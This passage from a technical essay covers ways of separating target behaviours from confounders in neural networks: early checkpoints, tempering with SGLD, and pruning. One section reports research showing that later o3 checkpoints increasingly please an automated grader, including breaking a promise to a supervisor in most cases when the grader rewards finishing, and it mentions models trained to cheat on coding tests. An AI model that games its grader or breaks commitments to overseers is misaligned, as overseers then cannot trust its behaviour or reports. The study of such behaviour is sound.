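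Setting the cutoff is easier with planted errors. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) assigned some training images to an extra class that doesn't exist. For every image, they measured how far the score for its given label was above the highest score for any other label, and averaged this over training. The images in the fake class are all mislabeled, so their averages indicate what to expect from other mislabeled images in the same run. A researcher choosing a checkpoint for a language model could likewise plant text that can be predicted only by using the confounder, but this requires control over the training data.

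### Shortcuts in image classifiers

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the developers didn't intend the network to use. The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training images the background usually predicts which one is shown.

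| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would get 95% of these images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

Networks usually pick up the background before they can recognize the birds reliably, since it is both simple and highly predictive. An early checkpoint therefore can't isolate bird recognition. It can still find the images on which the background is misleading, because those are the ones it gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network for $T$ passes through the data, collects the set $E$ of training images it misclassifies, and then trains a second network from scratch with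 extra weight on them:

$$L = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. On Waterbirds, $T$ was 60 and $\lambda$ was 100. The paper also used CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities in which the network has to recognize blond hair and gender is the shortcut.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
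|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Training with known groups | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Using an early network's errors gives most of the benefit of knowing every training image's group, but it reduces average accuracy somewhat.

The results depend heavily on the stopping point, and the best $T$ was 60 on Waterbirds but only 1 on CelebA. If the first network stops too early, it misclassifies many ordinary images as well as the exceptions. If it trains too long, it memorizes the exceptions and the set $E$ becomes empty. The researchers chose $T$ and $\lambda$ using a validation set in which they knew each image's group, and the method lost its advantage when they chose by average accuracy instead. So the method still needs some group labels to choose the checkpoint, though not to train.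 Anyone running a checkpoint sweep has the same problem and needs at least a few examples on which the target and the confounder are known to differ.

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that the separation can appear sooner, and in the network's outputs as well as its errors. They proved that in a two-layer network, the early outputs separate examples with a strong shortcut from the rest of their class. Their method groups the images of each class by the network's outputs after an epoch or two, then samples the small groups more often. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to about 92%, roughly as high as when the groups are known.

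*Just Train Twice* gives extra weight to examples with high early loss, while the methods for finding wrong labels throw them out. On data with both a shortcut and wrong labels, *Just Train Twice* would give extra weight to mislabeled examples, and the other methods would throw out correctly labeled examples that the shortcut gets wrong. A researcher would need other information to tell the two kinds of example apart.

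A network can also misclassify a group even though it has learned the intended feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took ordinarily trained networks and refit only the last layer on a small set with balanced groups. This matched much more elaborate methods on Waterbirds. The networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their last layer relied too much on the background. An early checkpoint's errors show which feature dominates the output, but they are weak evidence about the network's internal mechanisms.

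### Shortcuts that are harder than the intended feature

All of this assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested both this case and the reverse, using images of digits in which color and shape nearly always went together. Networks trained to name the digit relied on color and failed on digits with an unusual color, but networks trained to name the color learned it directly, and the correlation with shape did little harm.

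Early errors don't help find a shortcut that is harder to learn than the intended feature. A network that already recognizes the intended feature gets the exceptions to the shortcut right, so its errors are mostly blurry or unusual images, and giving those more weight doesn't discourage the shortcut. The network may still come to rely on the shortcut later. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, networks switched from using a digit's shape to using a more predictive watermark when they had more training images. If a similar switch happened within one run, the early checkpoint would rely less on the shortcut than the final model, and a researcher could use that checkpoint directly instead of using its errors to find exceptions to the shortcut.

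### Reward-seeking in a reinforcement learning run

Confounders are harder to plant in reinforcement learning, a later stage of language model training. The model writes answers, a grader (often an automated program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can score well by doing what the user wants or by working out what the grader rewards, and its answers look the same whenever the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two conflict. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

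The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They changed each checkpoint's beliefs by training it further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents described what different parties prefer but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

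One copy of the checkpoint learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style $f$ and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy writes code in style $f$, $G$ stands for the grader and $D$ for the other party, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Both parties have to appear in the documents because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. In early attempts with one party at a time, the method didn't reveal which party a model had been trained to please.

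The researchers knew the right answer for three test models, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. After that training, the average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second.

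In o3, the grader gap tended to grow over the run. It rose clearly on two sets of coding tasks, but the evidence on two others was mixed. The most striking result comes from a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then can't finish its task without it. In the documents for this test, the grader and OpenAI's leadership reward different things, one finished tasks and the other honesty. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

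| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

### Reward-seeking or growing capability

A larger gap could mean that the model cares more about the grader, or only that it has become better at absorbing the documents and remembering them during a task. Suppose a model recalls them in a share $r$ of tasks and then follows the grader in a share $g$ of those. If it behaves the same in both copies whenever it doesn't recall them, the gap is

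$$r g - r(1-g) = r(2g-1).$$

Even if the model's preference about whom to please doesn't change, with $g$ fixed at 0.7, the gap grows from 8 points when the model recalls the documents in 20% of tasks to 32 points when it recalls them in 80%.

As a control for this, Højmark and colleagues also set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, and those gaps changed much less over the run. This rules out a general shift in favor of whatever the documents describe. But if a model has no preference between users and leadership, $g$ is 0.5 and the gap is zero however well it remembers, so gaps that stay near zero are weak evidence about memory.

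The promise test gives firmer evidence about the late checkpoint. On the simple formula, a gap of 78 points requires $g$ to be at least 0.89, even with perfect recall. The early gap of 16 points could come from a weak preference with good recall, or from a preference as strong as the late checkpoint's with recall in about a fifth of tasks. The early checkpoint had learned something from the documents, since after training on either set it broke promises much less often than before. But that may only be because training on text about honesty made it more honest.

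The researchers considered several such explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise. They also acknowledged that recall stayed low on some tasks. In one example, a late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference for single quotes but not the leadership's preference for double quotes, so it wasn't choosing between two recalled preferences when it followed the grader's. Reporting the gap only for answers in which the model recalled both preferences would be a more direct test, although a model can use information without mentioning it.

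The early checkpoint already showed reward-seeking. On tests designed to provoke it, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. Studying honesty without this confounder would require a checkpoint from earlier in the run or from before reinforcement learning.

The o3 result also comes from a single run, so it can't establish that the order is reproducible. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the differing results may reflect a real difference between them. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean the setup was wrong for it.

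### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

A theory of what reinforcement learning favors would help researchers judge when a confounder is likely to appear. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how traits spread in a population. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$, and let its advantage $A(a)$ be its reward minus the average reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the probability by about $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$. If $s(a)$ is the strength of some trait in the answer, its average changes by

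$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] \approx \eta \sum_a \pi(a)\,A(a)\,s(a) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, A).$$

A trait spreads if it tends to occur in high-scoring answers, even if the score doesn't depend on it. The paper first demonstrated this with an artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

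For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is $q(1-q)\delta$, where $q$ is the share of answers with the trait and $\delta$ is how much more reward they earn. If no answer has the trait, nothing can reinforce it. If $\delta$ stays constant, the log-odds of the trait rise at a steady rate, and the time it takes to reach half of all answers is

$$T = \frac{1}{\eta\,\delta}\ln\frac{1-q_0}{q_0},$$

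where $q_0$ is the starting share. A trait that starts at 0.1% takes about three times as long as one that starts at 10%. The starting share matters for the same reason in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, which describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in reinforcement learning.

If reasoning about the grader mostly occurs in the same answers as careful testing of code, training makes both more common together, and no checkpoint from the run has one without the other. Changing the training tasks so that only one of them is rewarded would work better than sweeping checkpoints for one that separates them.

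Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about such changes have mostly been qualitative so far, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

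To see why, suppose a general strategy works in all $N$ environments, a specialized one works in only one of them, and both earn the same extra reward where they work. Each step of training uses one environment, so the general strategy gains from every step and the specialized one from a share $1/N$ of them. If $u$ is the total gain in log-odds that training can give a strategy, then the ratio of general to specialized answers in that environment is

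$$\frac{g}{s} = \frac{g_0}{s_0}\,e^{u(1 - 1/N)}.$$

If the ratio starts at 1 to 100 and $u = 6$, it stays there with one environment, rises to about 1 to 5 with two, and passes 2 to 1 with ten. This calculation leaves out a lot, including that the advantage shrinks as good strategies take over. *Physics of RL* uses a fuller toy model and finds that greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

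None of this identifies the motive behind the behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several similar motivations that carry different risks. The grader gap can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose, because both change their behavior when their beliefs about the grader change.

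Early checkpoints may also reveal less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stay fairly stable during reinforcement learning, while the model's choice among them changes. An early checkpoint would then contain the same patterns as a late one, but in different proportions. A researcher could therefore sample many answers from a single checkpoint and sort them by pattern, which avoids comparing two sets of weights.

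## Tempering as a way of weakening a model

Checkpoint experiments are possible only if the developer saved copies of the model during training and shares them, but tempering needs just the finished model and some data. It adds random noise to the trained weights, favoring noise that raises the loss only a little, so the resulting models should keep the computations that help prediction most. The researcher sets a temperature, with higher values allowing noise that raises the loss more.

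### The tempered local posterior

Tempering draws new weights at random from a distribution around the trained ones. The probability density of a weight setting $w$ is

$$\pi(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)\,\exp\left(-n\beta L(w)\right).$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained weights and $L(w)$ is the average loss of $w$ on a sample of $n$ examples. The first factor is the prior, a bell curve centered on $w^*$ that gets narrower as $\gamma$ increases. The second factor favors weights with low loss, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Since $\beta$ always appears multiplied by $n$, we call $t = 1/(n\beta)$ the temperature, which has the same units as the loss.

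At $t = 0.01$, for example, if two weight settings are equally far from $w^*$, the one with the higher loss is 2.7 times less likely when the losses differ by 0.01 and 148 times less likely when they differ by 0.05. As the temperature rises, the loss matters less, until the noise depends only on the prior.

A simple identity describes how any score changes along the way. As Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, explains, the average of a score $f$ over the sampled weights changes with $\beta$ at the rate

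$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = -n\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, L).$$

When $f$ measures copying, slightly lowering the temperature improves copying only if, among the models already sampled, those with lower loss also copy better. A researcher can therefore use samples at one temperature to estimate what will happen at nearby ones.

### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Nobody can compute this distribution directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual approximation is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained weights and repeats the update

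$$w_{s+1} = w_s - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_s) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\gamma\,(w_s - w^*) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_s,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. Each update has three parts.

1. A gradient step lowers the loss on a random batch $B$, as in ordinary training. The higher the temperature, the smaller this step.
2. A pull toward the trained weights grows with the distance from them.
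3. Random noise $\xi_s$ pushes every weight up or down.

After enough updates, the noise and the other two parts should balance. The researcher discards the weight settings from before that point and treats the later ones as samples. Most work in singular learning theory then averages the loss over many samples. Vaintrob suggests the simpler approach of running the interpretability experiment on one sampled model.

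How far the weights move in some direction depends on how steeply the loss rises there. Suppose the loss rises as $\tfrac{1}{2}hu^2$, where $u$ is the displacement and $h$ the curvature. For small steps, the noise and the two restoring parts balance when

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2] = \frac{1}{n\beta h + \gamma}, \qquad \text{extra loss} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{h}{n\beta h + \gamma}.$$

The table shows three directions at $n\beta = 1{,}000$, a temperature of 0.001, with $\gamma = 100$.

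| Curvature | Typical displacement | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.00050 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.00025 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 |

The weights move furthest in directions that don't change the loss. In a steep direction they barely move, but this still adds about half the temperature to the loss, however steep the direction is. A large network has many steep directions, so the total extra loss can be far greater than the temperature.

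### Which circuits go first

Vaintrob predicts that tempering removes circuits in order of efficiency, meaning how much a circuit lowers the loss per unit of complexity. The prediction follows from the formula for the posterior if circuits are independent of each other and either present or absent. Suppose a circuit lowers the loss by $\Delta$, and only a fraction $e^{-c}$ of nearby weight settings contain it, because its weights have to be set precisely. Then $c$ measures its complexity, and the odds that a sampled model contains the circuit are roughly

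$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta}{t} - c\right).$$

The circuit is therefore likely to survive as long as its efficiency $\Delta/c$ is above the temperature.

Vaintrob's own example is French verbs. Most follow a rule, so one circuit can conjugate thousands, while an irregular verb needs its own circuit. The numbers in this version are invented.

| Circuit | Complexity | Loss it saves | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
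| Rule for regular verbs | 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Irregular forms of *dire* (to say) | 20 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Irregular forms of *coudre* (to sew) | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| One memorized sentence | 30 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |

At a temperature of 0.0001, a sampled model should have lost the sentence and the conjugation of *coudre* but still conjugate *dire* correctly. At 0.003 it should have only the rule left, and might write "vous disez" instead of the correct "vous dites", as children learning French sometimes do. That would be the temperature for studying the rule. At 0.01 the rule is gone too.

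The rule is the most complex circuit in the table, but it disappears last because so many words depend on it. Vaintrob therefore expects tempering to be good at removing memorized text and odd exceptions, which are complex relative to how much they contribute.

The order also depends on the data used to compute the loss. On a collection of sewing manuals, knowing *coudre* would reduce the loss much more, and that knowledge would survive to a higher temperature. Researchers should choose the data before running the experiment, so that they don't pick data that favors the behavior they hope to find.

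### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory summarizes the surroundings of a trained model in one number, the local learning coefficient. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the trained model. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears. The exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the model has one weight and the loss rises with the square of the displacement, the acceptable range has a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss rises with the fourth power, $\lambda = 1/4$, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

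Two weights can also share one constraint. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, an increase in $u$ can cancel a decrease in $v$, and $\lambda$ is still 1/2. With $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$, and it reaches that value only if the data fix every weight independently. Roughly, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which changing the weights raises the loss.

Sampling gives an estimate of it. The amount of volume at an extra loss of about $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda - 1}$, and tempering multiplies this by $e^{-\varepsilon/t}$. The average extra loss under the resulting distribution is $\lambda t$, so

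$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)}{t} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right).$$

Vaintrob expects this estimate to reveal a spectrum of circuits. In a simple model, it should stay flat over a range of temperatures and then jump when the temperature passes the efficiency of another group of circuits. The length of each flat stretch should indicate how much those circuits contribute in total, as the brightness of a line in a star's spectrum indicates how many atoms emit that color.

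### Why the estimate changes with temperature

Changing the temperature affects the second factor of the posterior in the same way as multiplying the loss by a constant. If the loss doubles, the settings within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum are those that used to be within $\varepsilon/2$. Their volume is smaller, but it still shrinks with the same exponent as $\varepsilon$ does toward zero. A true learning coefficient therefore can't depend on the temperature, which seems to rule out Vaintrob's spectrum.

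The answer is that the true coefficient describes the limit of vanishing extra loss, while the estimate comes from samples at a finite distance. Adding up the extra loss from the formula above over all directions $i$, and dividing by the temperature, gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i + \gamma}.$$

A direction adds nearly one half to the estimate if its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and almost nothing if its curvature is well below. At a lower temperature more directions contribute, so the estimate changes even though the limit doesn't.

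The estimate has flat stretches only if there are gaps between the curvatures. For example, with $\gamma = 1$, ten directions of curvature 1 and a hundred of curvature one millionth, the estimate is about 5 at both $n\beta = 100$ and $n\beta = 1{,}000$, then rises to 30 at a million and 54.5 at a hundred million.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) looked for such gaps in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They measured the curvatures for each of its 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers at all 154 checkpoints. They found no gap in the curvatures and no flat stretch in the estimate. At the final checkpoint, the estimate roughly quadrupled for each tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$ from ten thousand to a million, and rose faster beyond that.

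This is evidence against a clean spectrum in language models, but Vaintrob predicted flat stretches only for simple algorithms and thought that a language model's millions of behaviors would overlap. The measurement also covers only small displacements of one component at a time, and losing a whole circuit would require much larger ones.

### Behaviors that fade together

Overlap makes it harder to isolate a behavior, even if the spectrum itself is of no interest. Readers of Vaintrob's first post objected that tempering would partly weaken many behaviors instead of switching them off one at a time. Vaintrob agreed that this is likely for most behaviors. Vaintrob expects a circuit to fade exponentially above its own characteristic temperature. In physics, the temperatures at which different forces matter are many orders of magnitude apart, but the characteristic temperatures of circuits in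 a neural network probably aren't.

Suppose a behavior's strength falls with temperature $t$ as $e^{-t/t_c}$, where $t_c$ is the behavior's characteristic temperature. Raising the temperature to three times the confounder's $t_c$ leaves the confounder at 5% of its strength. The table shows how much of the target behavior remains.

| Target's characteristic temperature, relative to the confounder's | Target's remaining strength |
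|---|---|
| 2 times | 22% |
| 10 times | 74% |
| 100 times | 97% |

Even in the idealized formula, where each circuit is either present or absent in a sample, a circuit can fade gradually as the temperature rises. The odds that the rule for regular verbs, with a complexity of 100, is present go from about 65 to 1 in favor at a temperature of 0.0048 to 47 to 1 against at 0.0052. A circuit with a complexity of 2, however, would still be present in about a quarter of samples at twice its threshold temperature, so simple confounders could be the hardest to remove completely.

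The evidence from small models is encouraging but limited. Plummer varied $\beta$ in three of them, including a neural network with more units than it needed. In each model, quantities that describe its structure collapsed, and their fluctuations peaked sharply, as in a phase transition. These models are much simpler than a language model, and Plummer sampled from the whole posterior, not just the region around one trained network.

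The blog post *Interpreting Complexity* tested memorization directly, using a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, 10% of them mislabeled, until it matched nearly all the given labels. During SGLD, the loss rose much more on the mislabeled images than on the others. A simple classifier identified the mislabeled images with more than 95% accuracy using only how the loss on each image changed over 1,000 updates. This fits the prediction that the model loses memorized examples first.

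But in a network trained without wrong labels, the loss rose most on misshapen and ambiguous digits. Tempering may therefore have the same difficulty as early checkpoints in separating mislabeled examples from correct but unusual ones.

*Interpreting Complexity* also covers a small transformer that learned both modular addition and modular multiplication. Grouping the problems by how their losses changed during sampling gave different groups at different temperatures. Multiplication problems separated by number of digits at one temperature, and addition problems separated by answer at another. But the post uses "high temperature" in two opposite senses, so it is unclear which structure disappears first. Similar groupings can also arise without learning, since images of the same digit clustered tightly even in an untrained network.

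### Samples that lose different circuits

Two models sampled at the same temperature can be damaged in different ways. For example, if a model has one robust circuit and two fragile ones, most samples might lose exactly one of the fragile circuits. An average over samples would then show both fragile circuits at about half strength, even though hardly any individual model has both at half strength.

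This is especially likely when two circuits can do the same job. In the Gettysburg example, losing either copying or recall lowers the probability of "years" only from 0.95 to 0.90, which raises the loss on that word by about 0.05. If losing both lowers the probability to 0.01, the loss rises by about 4.6. On text like this, some sampled models may keep copying and lose recall while others do the opposite, but tempering is much less likely to remove both.

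Real models have redundancy of this kind. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, Ji and colleagues found that switching off all eight attention heads in the first layer at once changed the model's predictions far more than the sum of the changes from switching off each head alone.

Researchers can deal with this by measuring the target and the confounder separately in every sampled model, then running the experiment on the models that lack the confounder. Variety among the samples helps, because a single temperature can produce some models with only copying and others with only recall. But a single sample, which Vaintrob proposes using, could be misleading.

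### Choosing a temperature

The standard temperature in singular learning theory is $t = \log n / n$, up to a constant factor. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that this temperature is used because, under certain technical conditions, it makes the estimated coefficient approach the true one as $n$ grows. With a million examples, this temperature is about 0.000014.

Vaintrob considers the standard temperature far too low for interpretability. Memorizing one example lowers the average loss by roughly $1/n$, so this temperature is just high enough that memorizing a single example isn't worth the added complexity. In the table of French verbs, it would remove the memorized sentence and *coudre*, and little else. Explanations of what a network does usually leave a much larger part of its loss unexplained. The standard temperature also depends only on the number of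 examples, not on the network or the behavior under study.

Alternatively, Vaintrob suggested starting from the difference between the model's loss and the best available model's loss, since the model is already imprecise by that amount. Most experiments would need an even rougher scale, up to the point where the effect under study is about to disappear.

Tempering raises the loss by $\lambda t$ on average, so setting the temperature equal to the gap in loss between two models would raise the loss by far more than that gap. Even at the standard temperature, a model with a coefficient $\lambda$ of 10,000 would have about 0.14 of extra loss. Much of that would come from small movements in thousands of directions, which would not necessarily destroy any circuit worth studying, so the total loss of a sampled model is a poor guide to which circuits it has lost.

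### How well the samplers work

All of this assumes that SGLD samples from the right distribution, but Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing proofs don't cover typical neural networks. The proofs generally require the gradient of the loss to grow no faster than the weights. In a linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights, so with two layers, doubling large weights multiplies the gradient by about eight. Related samplers are known to diverge when the gradient grows faster than the weights.

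Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark in place of a proof. It uses multilayer linear networks, for which mathematicians have recently worked out the exact learning coefficient. They tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and each sampler gave the right coefficient on average at some step size. With plain SGLD, however, many runs broke down at the step sizes where the average was right.

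The best sampler was SGLD with RMSProp, which adjusts the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and its estimates varied less. Its failures were also easy to spot, because steps that were too large produced absurd coefficients or no number at all, while plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but wrong estimates. In a small language model with four layers of attention heads, whose true coefficients are unknown, the RMSProp version again gave more consistent estimates over training.

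No sampler was best in every case. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low for networks with the most freedom to move their weights, while the RMSProp version's estimates were too high for networks with less freedom.

These results are useful for estimating the coefficient, but they are weaker evidence about tempering as a way to weaken a model. The coefficient depends only on the average extra loss, so the benchmark would score two samplers equally if their models had the same average loss, even if those models were missing different circuits.

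### Tempering a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on sampling in a larger language model. They first used ordinary interventions to trace the circuit Pythia uses to predict the correct closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They then defined a region around the trained weights in which the model's predictions stay almost the same, meaning that accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points and other measures stay within similar limits.

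SGLD left this region every time when run with the default settings of a standard software library. Ji and colleagues ran 48 chains (separate sampling runs) on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. After 160 updates with the smaller of two step sizes, the weights had typically moved by about three times their usual size, and the noise determined nearly all of that distance.

The sampler also made the model better at the task, lowering the full model's loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 0.81 at the final checkpoint. Pythia was trained on general text, so its weights weren't at a minimum for bracket strings, and the sampler's gradient steps trained it on them. The estimated coefficient was therefore negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions, although the true coefficient can't be negative. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how far the predictions move from the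 trained model's own predictions, instead of how well they fit the text, because the trained weights are at an exact minimum of that measure. Ji and colleagues used it for their other experiments.

At a much higher temperature, the loss rose to 10.6. An untrained Pythia model starts at about 10.8, so sampling had erased nearly everything the model had learned about the task. Without the gradient steps, the loss was 11.6, which means the steps had preserved very little.

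A stronger pull toward the trained weights doesn't help either. Ji and colleagues estimate that $\gamma$ would have to be about 700,000 to hold the chains inside the region, compared with the default of 100. At that strength, the pull overwhelms the gradient, and the sampler only adds noise from the prior.

They also tried a more careful sampler, which rejects some proposed moves so that the samples follow the intended distribution. They used it on seven components at six checkpoints, with three widths of the prior and five temperatures. For each of the 630 combinations, they sampled once with the real loss and once with a quadratic approximation. In 405 combinations, both versions passed the main diagnostics, which require four independent chains to agree and to contain enough effectively independent samples.

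The combinations that reliably passed the diagnostics had temperatures of 0.0001 or higher and priors that moved each weight by no more than about 15% of its usual size. Ji and colleagues write that in this range "the posterior is still the prior." The estimated coefficient grew almost in proportion to $n\beta$, as it would if the data had no influence on the samples. In a direction of curvature $h$, the data reduce the variance of the noise by a factor of $1 + n\beta h/\gamma$, which was close to 1 for most directions. The data should start to matter more at temperatures of 0.00001 and below, but the chains mostly failed the diagnostics there.

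So the samples that passed were close to random noise. Random noise also weakens a model, but it doesn't specially protect efficient circuits, and Vaintrob's prediction depends on that protection.

The results also depend on how the noise is scaled. Ji and colleagues compared how the estimated coefficients ranked components with the ranking they got by switching components off. When they scaled the noise to the usual size of the weights, the rank correlation was 0.64 on bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. When they added the same absolute amount of noise to every weight, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. Since the scaling changes which components look sensitive, it probably also changes which behaviors a tempered model loses first, so the scaling should be fixed before the experiment, as the data should.

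A weakened model has to predict differently, so leaving the region of stable predictions isn't a failure in itself. The useful temperatures lie somewhere between those that barely change the model and those that erase everything it has learned. Ji and colleagues didn't track separate behaviors through that range. A researcher could test Vaintrob's prediction there using behaviors of known frequency, such as regular and irregular verb forms. The prediction would hold if tempering removed them in order of efficiency and plain noise that raised the loss by the same amount removed them in a different order.

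## Pruning as a way of weakening a model

Pruning sets some weights to zero, whereas tempering moves every weight a little. Pruning doesn't depend on a sampler that may fail, and the researcher controls its strength through the sparsity, the share of weights removed. Tested methods already exist because developers prune models to save memory and computing time.

There are two ways to choose which weights to remove. A general rule ranks them without reference to any particular behavior. A subnetwork search looks for a small set of weights that can perform a chosen task and removes the rest.

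### General pruning rules

The simplest general rule is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. But a small weight can matter a lot if its input is large. Wanda, the method introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), therefore gives the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ the score

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert,$$

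where $\lVert X_j \rVert$ measures how large input $j$ is over a sample of text. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight first, and Wanda the first.

SparseGPT, another common method, prunes each layer so that its output on a sample of text stays as close as possible to the original. Unlike Wanda, it also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones.

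None of these rules uses a score for the behavior under study, so it is informative if the behavior survives pruning. Wanda and SparseGPT are slightly less neutral than magnitude pruning because they depend on the sample of text. As with tempering, the researcher should choose that text before running the experiment.

### Searching for a subnetwork

In a subnetwork search, the trained weights $w$ stay fixed, and gradient descent instead trains a mask $m$ with one entry between 0 and 1 for each weight. A typical search minimizes

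$$L_{\text{task}}(m \odot w) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert m \rVert_1}{|m|},$$

where $m \odot w$ is the network with each weight multiplied by its mask entry. The second term is the average mask entry, so a larger $\lambda$ produces a smaller subnetwork. During the search, the program gradually pushes the entries toward 0 or 1. Some searches mask whole attention heads instead of single weights.

The search keeps whatever helps with the task, so, as Vaintrob warned, the task's survival says little about the original model.

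### Examples that pruned networks get wrong

General pruning can change many of a model's individual answers while leaving its average accuracy almost unchanged. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of sparsity. For each image, they compared the pruned networks' most common answer with that of 30 unpruned networks. If the two answers differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar. The table gives their results for ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images.

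| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Images with a different majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 5,136 |

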